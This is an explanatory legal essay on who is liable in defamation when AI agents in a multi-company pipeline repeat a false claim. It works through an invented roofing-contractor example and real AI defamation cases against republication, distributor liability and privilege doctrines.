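# Responsibility when AI agents repeat false claims received from other agents

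## Agent pipelines, false claims and who can be held responsible

An AI agent is a software system that takes steps towards a goal, such as searching the web, writing text and sending messages, with little human direction. Companies now connect agents in pipelines, where the output of one becomes the input of the next. If an agent early in a pipeline produces a false statement about a person or a business, later agents may repeat it until it reaches somebody who acts on it. Responsibility for compensating the victim could fall on everyone whose agent repeated the statement, only those with reason to doubt it, only the company where it began, or whichever company ran the agent in question. Courts have dealt with the human version of this problem for centuries, mostly through defamation law, which protects reputations against false statements, but they have only begun to apply that law to AI.

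*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes pipelines in which an orchestrator agent takes a task from a person or company and divides it among teams of specialised agents. The human overseer may communicate only with the orchestrator, while the other agents communicate among themselves. A pipeline can also run across several companies, possibly without anyone seeing all of it. The originating agent is the one that first produces a false claim. A relaying agent receives the claim from another agent and passes it on, changed or unchanged.

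### The Northgate example

The following case is invented. Three companies, Alpha, Beta and Gamma, each run one agent. Alpha's research agent collects public information about building contractors. It finds a regulator's notice of a fraud fine against a firm with a similar name, confuses the two firms and writes: "Northgate Roofing appears to have been fined for fraud." Beta's summarising agent condenses Alpha's findings and drops the words "appears to". Gamma's report-writing agent puts the flat accusation into a report for a buyer, who cancels a $100,000 contract with Northgate. No regulator ever fined Northgate. (A court would probably measure the loss by the profit on the job and not by its price, but $100,000 serves as a round figure.)

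A similar case has already arisen, though it involves a single company's AI. In March 2025 Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google over AI-generated search text that said the state's attorney general was suing the firm for deceptive sales practices. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the text cited four sources, none of which mentioned Wolf River. The attorney general had sued other solar companies and lenders. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claims, and the company documented $388,000 in terminated contracts in total. As of November 2025, a federal judge had not yet decided which court should hear the case.

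People make the same mistake without AI. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reporting agency, once told five subscribers that a contractor called Greenmoss Builders had filed for bankruptcy. According to LSD.Law's *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc*, a teenage employee of the agency had attributed a former Greenmoss employee's bankruptcy petition to Greenmoss itself. Greenmoss sued and won damages from a jury, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court in 1985, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Dun and Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc*. Dun & Bradstreet both made the error and sent it to the subscribers, so the case didn't involve the difficulty in Northgate, where it is unclear which company in the chain should pay.

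### How a false claim gets in

A false claim can enter a pipeline because a model invents it, because an outside source is wrong, or because somebody sets out to deceive. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list, which separates misreading from hallucination (a fluent statement with no basis in any source). For questions of responsibility, misreading belongs with invention, because the regulator's notice was accurate and Alpha's agent was the first to make the accusation against Northgate.

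An agent may copy a source correctly and still repeat a false claim. PPC Land reports that Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster, sued Microsoft and an Indian news outlet over an article that falsely stated he faced trial for sexual misconduct. The outlet had used a chatbot to produce the article, and Microsoft's MSN portal then carried it. An agent that searched for Fanning's name and summarised the article on MSN would have repeated the false claim without making an error of its own.

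Deception can be a planted web page or an agent whose operator wants it to mislead other agents, and a rival of Northgate's could try either. Either way, a person has lied, and Northgate has an obvious person to sue if it can identify them. Invention is harder for the law because possibly nobody saw the claim before the buyer did, let alone believed or disbelieved it.

The later agents often cannot tell these cases apart. Becker and colleagues ran experiments to measure how false claims spread among agents that are not trying to deceive. They observe that agents rely on one another's intermediate outputs as evidence. Beta's agent had Alpha's sentence, but unless it went looking, it did not have the notice that would have exposed the mix-up.

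### Cause, blame and liability

All three agents helped cause the cancellation, in the sense that the buyer would not have read the sentence if any one of them had left it out. Beta's agent also made matters worse by removing the word "appears", which might have prompted a careful buyer to check whether the fine existed.

Blame is a moral judgement that depends on what people knew and could have done. An engineer at Beta who released the summariser despite noticing that it kept removing qualifications deserves some blame. An employee of Gamma who could not see Alpha's source may deserve none. Whether an AI system could ever deserve blame is a philosophical question that does not affect Northgate's compensation.

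Liability is legal responsibility, which in a case like this means that a court can order somebody to pay. Gabison and Xian analyze only liability, not moral responsibility. Liability does not always depend on who caused the harm or who was to blame. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it took every reasonable care. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US statute that protects those who carry other people's content online, can release a company from liability even if its bad behavior helped cause the harm.

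### Who can be sued

Northgate cannot sue the agents. A defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a company that can hold rights and duties. Software is neither, and it owns nothing from which to pay damages. When a passenger, Mr Moffatt, brought a claim over wrong fare information from Air Canada's website chatbot, the airline suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal that heard the claim replied, "This is a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada*), and the airline lost. Gabison and Xian expect such arguments to keep failing. They also distinguish AI agents from agents in the legal sense, who act on another's behalf, because that relationship needs the agreement of both sides and current AI agents cannot give theirs.

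The US states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 denying legal personhood to AI. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on AI consciousness in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2, and its sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, criticises these measures for treating an unsettled scientific question as permanently settled, but does not object to the aim of keeping liability on companies. A pending Ohio bill addresses liability more explicitly. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the bill as introduced would bar AI systems from bearing liability, make users responsible for harm caused by the systems they use, and hold developers and manufacturers liable in some circumstances.

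Delaware is considering a different approach, which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. An AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company" from day to day, and the company could sue and be sued in its own name. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the private side of the project, so both have a stake in the plan. Even under this plan, the defendant would be the company rather than the agent. The company's single owner would be liable for its debts only after leaving it short of capital or using it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. If Alpha were such a company, Northgate could usually collect only from Alpha's own capital. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that the proposal was still a draft on 19 November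 2026 and had not been introduced.

The possible defendants are the people and companies that build the model an agent runs on (developers), run the agent (operators), or give it a task or receive its output (users). One company can fill more than one role, and courts have not settled which role makes a company the publisher of what an AI system writes. The lawyers Markus Funk and Hope Anderson, in Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), name the system's owner, developer and deployer as candidates.

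In the Northgate case, the natural targets for a claim are the operators, Alpha, Beta and Gamma, though a developer is also a possible target. Gabison and Xian explain that anyone harmed by a defective product can claim against anyone in its supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. If a service causes the harm, a court normally asks whether the provider took reasonable care. Software has features of both, and in their view, the more autonomous an agent is, the closer it is to a service. The buyer, who is Gamma's user, defames nobody by reading and believing a report, but might do so by forwarding it to a colleague.

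### What Northgate would have to prove

American courts often take the elements of defamation from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, whose members are judges, academics and practising lawyers. A Rhode Island opinion available on Justia quotes these elements. The claimant must prove a false and defamatory statement about the claimant, its publication to a third party without a legal privilege, fault amounting at least to negligence, and damages, although for some kinds of statement courts do not require proof of particular harm. The wording may change because the Institute has a *Torts* project on defamation and privacy, though the project's 2026 tentative draft opens with the same elements.

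Northgate can easily prove that the accusation of fraud was false, and such an accusation plainly damages a contractor's reputation. The buyer also believed the report, which helps Northgate's case. PPC Land notes that in May 2025 a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's claim against OpenAI because the journalist who received false information about him from ChatGPT did not believe it. Northgate can show harm because its contract was cancelled.

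In this branch of law, a statement is published once one person other than its subject reads it, so Gamma published the accusation when its report reached the buyer. Alpha's position is less clear, because its sentence went to Beta's software and perhaps no person at Beta read it. It is doubtful whether a message from one machine to another counts as publication, so Northgate would do better to argue that Alpha's sentence reached the buyer through Beta and Gamma.

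That leaves fault, on which most of the argument turns. At common law before 1964 a claimant did not have to prove any. For a statement that was defamatory on its face, CALI's *Introduction to Defamation’s Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)* lists only publication without privilege, together with financial loss or a type of accusation from which the court would presume damage. The Supreme Court has since read the First Amendment to require more, and the law professor Eugene Volokh sets out the resulting levels in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?*:

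- Strict liability, where the publisher pays however careful it was, survives in a few states for statements about private people on purely private matters.
- Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is the minimum in most states when the claimant is a private person or firm.
- Actual malice applies to public officials and public figures. It has nothing to do with spite, and means that the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth.

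Northgate is an ordinary roofing firm, so it would normally have to prove negligence. A court might ask whether Alpha had its agent match company registration numbers before linking a fine to a name, whether Beta had ever tested if its summariser dropped qualifications, and whether Gamma checked an accusation of fraud before sending it to a customer. Funk and Anderson argue that these questions have to be about the companies' conduct, because an algorithm cannot form the state of mind that fault requires. Courts may look instead at how a company designed, trained and deployed its system, and at whether it corrected errors after they were reported.

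*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from the Delaware House of Representatives, contains another solution. Under it, an AI agent and its company would be presumed to know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. Alpha's agent had read the notice naming the right firm. If a court applied that presumption in a defamation case, Alpha would arguably be presumed to have known that its statement was false, which is actual malice, even though no human there had noticed the error.

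For now, judges are applying existing law. In July 2026 a Delaware court allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with his suit against Google over false claims generated by its Bard chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams saw the dispute as "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this early stage on existing precedents. Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased the chatbot against him, citing the chatbot's own output as evidence. Adams declined to dismiss that theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

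A false claim that harms nobody's reputation falls under rules other than defamation, such as negligent misrepresentation, whose requirements Pinsent Masons lists. Moffatt recovered damages from Air Canada for negligent misrepresentation.

### Four answers to who owes Northgate what

Northgate can recover its $100,000 only once, however many companies are liable. Gabison and Xian note that a court may hold each defendant liable for the full amount if it cannot separate the causes of a loss. The four main views differ on how to divide the debt among the companies.

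Under the republication rule, Alpha, Beta and Gamma each owe Northgate the whole loss, because anyone who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as the person who first made it. Under distributor liability, Alpha owes the loss as the source of the claim, while Beta and Gamma owe it only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the claim was defamatory. Under an originator-only rule, which is how US courts have generally read Section 230 for online content, Alpha owes the whole loss and those who merely passed its claim on owe nothing. Under the rule that a company is responsible for its agents, Gamma owes Northgate for what its agent told the buyer, Alpha and Beta are responsible for what their agents wrote, and none of them can avoid liability by arguing that the software acted by itself.

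## The view that whoever repeats a claim answers for it like its author

Under the republication rule in section 578 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is "subject to liability as if he had originally published it". The rule makes an exception for distributors, such as booksellers. Where the rule applies, Northgate can sue Beta and Gamma as though their own agents had confused the two firms.

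The main argument for the rule is that repetition does harm of its own. Northgate lost nothing when Alpha's agent wrote the accusation, but it lost the contract when Gamma showed the accusation to a customer. If a news agency sends out a defamatory article, every newspaper that prints it is liable. Ronen Perry's *The Law and Economics of Online Republication* (2021) cites a federal court's view that a repetition threatens the victim's reputation as much as the original did. Perry himself thinks that only the originator should normally be liable for repetition online.

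Whoever repeats a claim also lends it their own credibility. The buyer may never have heard of Alpha, but it had ordered a report from Gamma, which it presumably trusted. If Gamma could avoid responsibility by blaming Alpha, Northgate would have no claim against the company whose report made it lose the job.

### Naming the source or expressing doubt

In an article for The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh imagines that Don writes, "Teresa alleges Paul committed armed robbery." Don's sentence is literally true because Teresa did allege it. But if Paul committed no robbery, he can often still sue Don, because courts look at whether the charge itself is true. Otherwise anyone could safely spread a false accusation by attributing it to someone else.

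Expressing doubt does not excuse Don either. In *Martin v. Wilson Publishing Co.*, a Rhode Island case from 1985, a newspaper reported a rumour that a local developer was guilty of arson, but told readers that some residents were stretching the facts and that fire officials suspected local children. The court held that the report could still be defamatory. Buell, in *Start Spreading the News* (2000), quotes a comment in the Restatement that people who repeat a charge are liable even if they say outright that they don't believe it, though a court may consider their disbelief when setting damages. Buell cites similar American decisions going back to 1834. A Kentucky court explained in 1900 that no reputation would be safe if people could escape liability for spreading a rumour by adding that they didn't believe it.

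So the words "appears to" would probably not have protected Alpha. In *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, another article for The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh points out that a writer can commit libel even while admitting that their memory may be faulty. Beta's removal of the words therefore does little to change whether the sentence is defamatory. The removal matters more for judging how much damage the sentence did and whether Beta was careless.

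AI systems add a complication because they sometimes cite a source that never made the claim. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that in May and June 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. Each overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement. Google argued that users could easily have checked the page. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin found that the precedents Google cited did not support the idea that linking to a correct source cures a defamatory statement. He let most of the claim proceed, though Keene has yet to prove his allegations.

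### Fault still has to be proved

People who repeat a statement, like original publishers, usually owe nothing unless they were at fault. If Paul is a private person, Don generally owes him nothing as long as Don reasonably believed Teresa. The section 578 rule is therefore narrower than its wording might suggest. It removes the defence that the statement was somebody else's, but Northgate must still prove the rest of its case against each company.

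Suppose Gamma regularly compares a sample of Alpha's findings with public records, has found very few errors, and has an employee review every accusation of crime. A jury might decide that Gamma took reasonable care despite missing this error. Gamma would then owe no damages, even though it repeated a defamatory claim. If Gamma instead forwards Alpha's findings without checking them, Northgate has a much stronger case. Gamma could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody had warned it about the claim, because a jury can ask whether a reasonable company would have checked.

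A public figure must prove actual malice, which is harder. Buell explains that, under the Supreme Court's decisions, failing to investigate does not prove actual malice by itself, but it may do so if there were obvious reasons to distrust the informant or the report. An expression of doubt can therefore hurt the person who repeats a claim. If Gamma's agent labeled an accusation against a senator "low confidence", and an employee saw the label and sent the report anyway, the senator's lawyers would cite the label as evidence that Gamma had serious doubts. If no employee saw the label, the lawyers would have to persuade a court that a score produced by software can show what a company doubted.

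### Can a relaying agent refer the buyer to its source?

Some philosophers of testimony demand less of people who pass on what they have heard. Sanford Goldberg and Benjamin McMyler have argued that someone who believes a claim on another person's word may refer challenges back to that person. If Ann says that the last train leaves at eleven because the guard told her so, and Tom asks how she can be sure, she may tell him to ask the guard, even if she hasn't studied the timetable. People could know very little if they had to be able to defend everything they had learned from others.

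This may be compatible with the republication rule despite the apparent conflict, because Don may be entitled to refer anyone who doubts the robbery to Teresa and still owe Paul money. Ann and Tom are discussing what Tom should believe, while Paul wants compensation for what other people came to believe about him, and he never agreed to Don's relying on Teresa.

If Gamma's report had read, "Alpha's agent reports that Northgate Roofing was fined for fraud," the buyer would at least have known whom to ask, and Northgate would have known where to look for the error. In the original example, the buyer had neither Alpha's name nor any sign that the accusation came from elsewhere. Still, asking Alpha might not have helped the buyer much. Alpha may have kept no record of what its agent read. It could also reply that its agent wrote only that Northgate "appears to" have been fined, and refer questions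 about the unqualified accusation to Beta.

Tom can be sent to the guard because the guard vouched for the time of the train. An AI agent cannot take responsibility for a statement in that way, so Alpha, the company, would have to. But if Alpha's terms of service tell customers not to rely on its agent's output without checking it, Gamma would be referring the buyer to a company that has declined to vouch for the claim.

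The philosophical argument helps Gamma more on the question of fault. Trusting a competent source that takes responsibility for its work can be reasonable, and people who do so have a defense against a charge of negligence. They still have to choose the source sensibly and repeat it accurately, and Beta misreported what its source said.

### Exceptions that an agent might use

Courts recognise that people should sometimes be able to repeat an accusation that may be false. The fair report privilege protects an accurate and complete report, or a fair abridgement, of official proceedings. It exists to let the public know what courts and officials are doing, even when somebody in the courtroom is lying. In many states it protects a reporter who knows the statement is probably false, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Perry cites a federal decision that takes the protection away from publishers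 who adopt the accusation as their own with actual malice.

Of the exceptions, this is probably the most useful to AI agents, which can easily be set to summarise court filings and regulators' notices. If the regulator had named Northgate by mistake and Alpha's agent had accurately reported the notice, the privilege would probably have covered Alpha. It doesn't cover what the agent actually wrote, because the notice was about a different firm. Even if Alpha had the privilege, later agents could lose it if any of them dropped the reference to the regulator, because a bare statement that Northgate committed fraud doesn't report an official act.

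Neutral reportage is a narrower and more disputed privilege. It comes from *Edwards v. National Audubon Society*, a 1977 federal appeals court decision. It protects accurate and disinterested reporting of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. The privilege applies even if the reporter seriously doubts the charges, because the fact that such an organisation made them is news. Most courts that have considered the privilege have rejected it, and Buell notes that the Supreme Court has never directly addressed it.

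The Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected the neutral reportage privilege in *Norton v. Glenn* in 2004. A councilman had made sexual accusations against the council president and the mayor. A newspaper reported them accurately, without endorsing them, and printed the council president's denial. A jury found the accusations false, and the court held that the paper could be liable if it had published them knowing that they were probably untrue. Volokh sees considerable merit in the privilege, partly because voters could learn something from the accusations about the councilman who made them.

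An agent that summarises political news might qualify for the neutral reportage privilege in a state that accepts it. Alpha, Beta and Gamma would not, because Northgate is not a public figure, no prominent organisation had accused it of anything, and the privilege does not protect people who garble the charge. Buell proposes extending the privilege to charges from disreputable sources that have already reached a large audience, since the public then needs to know what is influencing events. That would not help Gamma either, because nobody was talking about Northgate before Gamma's report went out.

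Section 602 of the Restatement covers private warnings. A person may pass on a defamatory rumour, even one they don't believe, if they call it a rumour and if the parties' relationship, the importance of the interests at stake and the likely harm make that reasonable. In its examples, someone tells a friend about a rumour that the friend's employee is dishonest, and a parent tells a daughter about a rumour that her fiancé is an embezzler.

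Gamma's position has something in common with these cases. It was writing for one customer, who had a good reason to want to know whether a contractor was dishonest. Had its report said that an unconfirmed summary linked Northgate to a fine, and that the buyer should check with the regulator, Gamma could have tried to invoke section 602. It might still have failed, because a company that sells reports is not a friend or a parent, and Volokh describes the privilege as narrow. But Gamma gave up any chance of using it by stating the accusation as fact. The words that Beta's agent removed would not have excused anyone under the general rule, but keeping them, with a clearer label, might have made this exception available. (Newspapers also have a defence for reprinting stories from reputable wire services, which depends on whether they had reason to doubt the story.)

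### Rules that require endorsement or a wider audience

In the United States, Section 230 shields most people who repeat others' content online, so courts in other countries have more often had to decide when sharing makes a person liable. Perry divides their approaches into three models.

Under the endorsement model, people are liable only if they make the statement their own. Two German appeal courts held that sharing a Facebook post is not enough by itself, but one of them imposed liability because the user had added that the post was too worthy of consideration to be withheld. A Zurich court convicted a man in 2017 for clicking "like" on defamatory comments, but a court in New South Wales held that a "like" was not a sufficient endorsement.

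In a 2020 decision about posts attacking a local newspaper, Israel's Supreme Court asked instead whether the user had knowingly widened the audience. It held that sharing a post can create liability because the user deliberately shows it to more people, but liking a post does not, because the user cannot predict whether anyone else will see it as a result. The court also adopted the Attorney General's opinion that damages should take into account that somebody else had already published the statement.

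In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), most of the judges on Canada's Supreme Court held that a hyperlink to a defamatory page does not publish its content, since readers still have to follow the link. Someone who repeats the defamatory content itself may be liable.

Gamma would have trouble defending itself under any of these models. It stated the accusation in its own voice, repeated its substance and brought it to a new reader. It could argue that it did not *knowingly* widen the audience because no employee had seen the sentence, but it had set up its agent to send reports to customers.

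The models matter more for Beta, or for an agent designed to pass claims on differently. An agent that quotes Alpha's sentence word for word, names Alpha and adds no comment can fairly argue that it endorsed nothing. If it sends only a link to Alpha's findings, *Crookes* might protect its operator. That reasoning is less convincing if the receiving agent opens every link automatically, because then no reader separately decides to look. Perry also warns that the choice of model does not reliably predict the result, as the German and Swiss cases illustrate.

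### Whether a message to another agent counts as publication

Publication requires a third party, and software may not qualify as one. In 1849 an English court held a newspaper liable for selling an old issue to a man the Duke of Brunswick had sent to buy it. The court reasoned that the sale lowered the duke's reputation "in the mind of the agent". American courts have not followed the decision, which concerned a human agent sent by the claimant himself. Still, the reasoning fits the usual view that a reputation exists in other people's minds. On that view, Alpha published nothing when it sent its sentence to Beta's summariser.

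There is a respectable argument that delivering a defamatory statement to software that a company uses to make its decisions should count as publication, even if no human reads it, but the point appears to be unsettled. The Restatement defines a defamatory statement as one that tends to lower somebody's reputation *or* to deter others from dealing with them. Suppose the buyer is a company whose agent reads Gamma's report and automatically cancels the contract. The buyer has stopped dealing with Northgate because of a false accusation that no human has read. If a court required a human reader, Northgate would have no defamation claim for the same loss it would suffer if a person had read the report, and companies could reduce their liability by taking people out of the process.

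The number of companies in a pipeline matters more than the number of agents, because the case for publication is weaker if one company runs both the agent that sends a claim and the agent that receives it. American courts disagree about whether a message between two employees of the same company counts as publication, because some regard it as the company talking to itself. If the message passes between two programs and no employee reads it, the company has arguably only processed its own data. It publishes the claim when the result goes to an outsider. Had Alpha run all three agents, Northgate would have had one defendant and would not have needed the republication rule.

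None of this is likely to protect Alpha in the Northgate case, because a person did read the final report. Perry explains that most legal systems hold the originator of a statement liable for its foreseeable consequences, including its repetition by others. Alpha supplied findings to a company whose agent summarises them for further use, so it was foreseeable that a customer would eventually read them. Northgate could make the same argument against Beta.

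Gamma may have published the accusation more than once. American courts usually treat all copies of one newspaper edition as a single publication, but the Restatement treats each separate communication by the same person as its own publication. If Gamma's agent writes a new report for each of fifty customers, Northgate could argue that there were fifty publications, each with its own time limit for suing.

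OpenAI has tried a different argument about publication. In Mark Walters's suit, it described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" whose users own its output and are responsible for it, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. On this account, ChatGPT was helping a user write something that nobody had yet published. The Georgia court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 and gave no explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Alpha could try the same argument if its contract gives Beta ownership of whatever its agent writes. The argument would fit Gamma poorly because its customer had ordered a finished report.

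### Walters v. OpenAI and the value of a warning

OpenAI won on other grounds, and the decision is the best authority for companies that hope to protect themselves with warnings. The user, Frederick Riehl, edited a website about guns and was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. When he gave it a link to the whole document, ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet, but after further attempts it produced a summary saying that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that Riehl already had a copy of the complaint. Within an hour and a half he knew that the summary was false.

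Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three separate reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had received repeated warnings, and ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link.

Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. He argued that releasing a product known to make things up was negligent, but Cason held that this would amount to strict liability. As a public figure on gun rights, Walters needed to show actual malice in any case. He also admitted that the statement had not harmed him.

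Eric Goldman, a law professor, argues in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that such a weak case offers only limited lessons. He observes that if OpenAI's warnings are enough to defeat liability, such suits are pointless. He also worries about measuring care by industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the practice courts will judge it by.

Volokh thinks that ordinary libel law gives warnings much less weight. A newspaper cannot protect itself by printing a front-page notice that some of its stories may be wrong. Users who accept a warning may give up their own rights, but not those of the person the output defames. Labeling something as fiction can work, because then nobody is asserting a fact. AI companies don't want that label, since they advertise their products as generally reliable.

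The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile, because Cason relied on what one unusually well-informed reader knew, and most readers know much less. When Google cited *Walters* in Keene's case, Judge Durkin found the situation wholly different because somebody who types a name into Google is looking for facts and has no particular reason to suspect the answer. Google says that a warning accompanies every AI Overview, but Keene's lawyers say that their own test searches showed none, and the judge left that dispute for later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene's amended complaint alleges that the false statements continued into late September 2026. ASIS International reports that a Bavarian court held Google responsible for AI Overviews even though users were cautioned to verify them.

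The reasoning in *Walters* is even harder to apply to a pipeline. The buyer who read Gamma's report had not agreed to Alpha's terms of service and did not know from experience how often Alpha's agent was wrong. The buyer would have seen Alpha's warning only if Beta and Gamma had passed it on, and Beta's agent had already deleted a much shorter one. It is also unclear what a "reasonable reader" would be when the reader is another agent. Riehl compared ChatGPT's answer with a document on his desk, but a summariser with no instruction to check its input may simply condense it. Northgate also suffered losses, whereas Walters did not.

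As AI becomes more trusted, even direct users may stop doubting its output as Riehl did. Nataly Tedone, a media lawyer writing for Inforrm in 2026, expects courts to find it harder to assume that users don't take AI output as fact. Tedone thinks wider republication of AI output will test the law more seriously than *Walters* did.

The part of the ruling about fault would still apply in a pipeline. Alpha could produce evidence that it worked hard to reduce errors, and Northgate would need an expert to answer it. But Alpha's warning might hurt the companies further along. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) supports the ruling partly because a journalist who repeats a chatbot's false claim can still be held liable. It argues that after so many warnings, relying on the output without checking it is negligent. If Alpha told Beta and Gamma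 that its agent makes mistakes, and they passed the agent's accusation on unchecked, Northgate could use the warning as evidence against them.

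## The view that a relay answers only if it had reason to know

Courts don't treat a bookshop owner who sells a libellous book like its author, even though each sale puts the libel before a new reader. Under the rule of distributor liability, set out in section 581 of the *Restatement (2d) of Torts*, people who merely deliver somebody else's defamatory statement are liable only if they knew, or had "reason to know", that it was defamatory.

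Under section 12 of the Restatement, people have "reason to know" a fact if they have information from which a person of reasonable intelligence would infer it, or would act on the assumption that it was true. "Should know" is wider because it also covers facts that people would have discovered by doing their duty to somebody else. A distributor who has seen nothing suspicious has no duty to investigate. Under the republication rule, by contrast, a jury can ask whether Gamma should have checked the accusation. If Gamma counts as a distributor, the jury has to start from the information Gamma already had, and Northgate loses if none of it pointed to a mistake.

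Courts do not always distinguish the two terms. Some say that a distributor is liable if it knew facts that created a duty to investigate, so a company may have to make a phone call to check a clue that proves nothing by itself.

### Booksellers, databases and wire copy

The usual argument for the rule is that a bookseller cannot read every book. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for possessing obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. Sellers would have stocked only what they had inspected, and the public would have had less to read. Later courts applied the same reasoning to libel, because the fear of damages can deter a seller as much as the fear of prosecution.

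A California appeals court adopted section 581 in *Osmond v. EWAP, Inc.* (1984) and ruled for the defendant, a chain of adult bookshops. The chain had sold a pornographic film whose carton falsely claimed that its star had played Eddie Haskell in the 1950s television series *Leave It to Beaver*. Kenneth Osmond, who had played Eddie, later became a Los Angeles police officer. The chain stocked between 10,000 and 15,000 films, and its president and vice-president, the only people who could order stock, swore that they had never heard of Osmond and did not recall seeing the carton. A friend of Osmond's who knew the truth had talked to a clerk about the film, but there was no evidence that anyone had told even the clerk that the claim was untrue.

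The court also had to interpret a comment in the Restatement, which says that a shop need not examine books from a reputable publisher but takes a risk if it stocks books from a publisher who has often put out "notoriously sensational or scandalous books". Arabian took "reputable" to refer to a publisher's record for truth, and Osmond had not shown that the film's producer had a bad one. Without that reading, Osmond's case might have looked strong.

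In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York extended the rule to online databases (edited version in *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?*, a set of readings for a course on internet law). CompuServe gave subscribers access to Rumorville, a daily newsletter that allegedly called a rival publication a "new start-up scam". One outside company produced the newsletter and another managed the forum that carried it. CompuServe had no chance to review an issue before subscribers could read it. The rival's owners argued that CompuServe had been alerted, because it had heard that people connected with them might be hacking into Rumorville. The court found this irrelevant because the hacking report gave CompuServe no information about the newsletter's contents.

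CompuServe's arrangement looks much like a pipeline, since text passed through several companies and nobody at the last one read it. But CompuServe could not review the newsletter in advance, while Beta's agent processes every word that Alpha sends. The volume of material is a poor excuse for not knowing what a message says when software has just summarised it, though it is a better excuse for not knowing whether the message is true.

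Newspapers are in a similar position when they print stories from news agencies. A small-town editor cannot re-report a trial a thousand miles away. American courts have protected such newspapers under the wire service defence, which dates from *Layne v. Tribune Co.*, a 1933 decision of the Florida Supreme Court. A newspaper usually has to show that it took the story from a reputable agency, did not know the story was false, had no reason from the story itself to suspect a mistake, and printed it without substantial change. Some courts treat this as a separate defence, and others treat it as a way of showing that the newspaper was not negligent.

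This is the more promising model for a relaying agent, but it would not help Beta on the original facts, because Beta made a substantial change when it removed "appears to". Gamma kept Beta's wording but put the accusation in a report of its own. Either company would also have to show that its supplier was reputable, which is easy when the supplier is the Associated Press but may be hard when it is a research agent that went on sale last spring.

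### What would give Beta reason to know

Suppose instead that Beta's agent had forwarded Alpha's sentence word for word, so that Beta could plausibly call itself a distributor. Anyone who read the sentence would see that it could damage Northgate. The question is therefore whether Beta had reason to know it was false. The court in *Osmond* looked for evidence that the defendant had such a reason.

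A complaint is the clearest case. Northgate might send Beta the regulator's notice and point out that the registration number on it belongs to another firm. Beta would then have information from which any sensible person would infer the mistake, and it would risk liability for every copy it sent afterwards. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains, defendants can be liable for continuing to publish a statement once they have the required state of mind. An unread complaint in a support inbox should probably count too, at least once Beta has had a reasonable time to open it. A vague complaint that Beta's software tells lies would do little more to give Beta reason to know than the hacking warning did in *Cubby*.

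Northgate had probably never heard of Beta and would have had no reason to write to it before the buyer cancelled. If a complaint were the only way to give notice, Alpha alone would owe Northgate for the lost contract, and Northgate would get nothing if Alpha had no money.

Now suppose that nobody complains, but Alpha sends the regulator's notice along with its sentence. Both are in the agent's context, the text the model processes when it writes its output. A clerk who read the two together would see that the names don't match. Whether Beta "has" this information depends on whose knowledge counts as Beta's.

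The court in *Osmond* looked mainly at the two officers who ordered stock. The common law also has rules of imputation, which determine when a principal (the person or company being represented) is deemed to know what its agent knows. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) places these rules within a relationship based on consent. The rules can readily cover an employee of Beta who opens Northgate's letter, but a court could apply them to the summariser only by analogy. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites scholarship on attributing knowledge to such systems, including Ayres and Balkin's argument that where software has no intentions of its own, courts can ascribe intentions to it or use objective standards.

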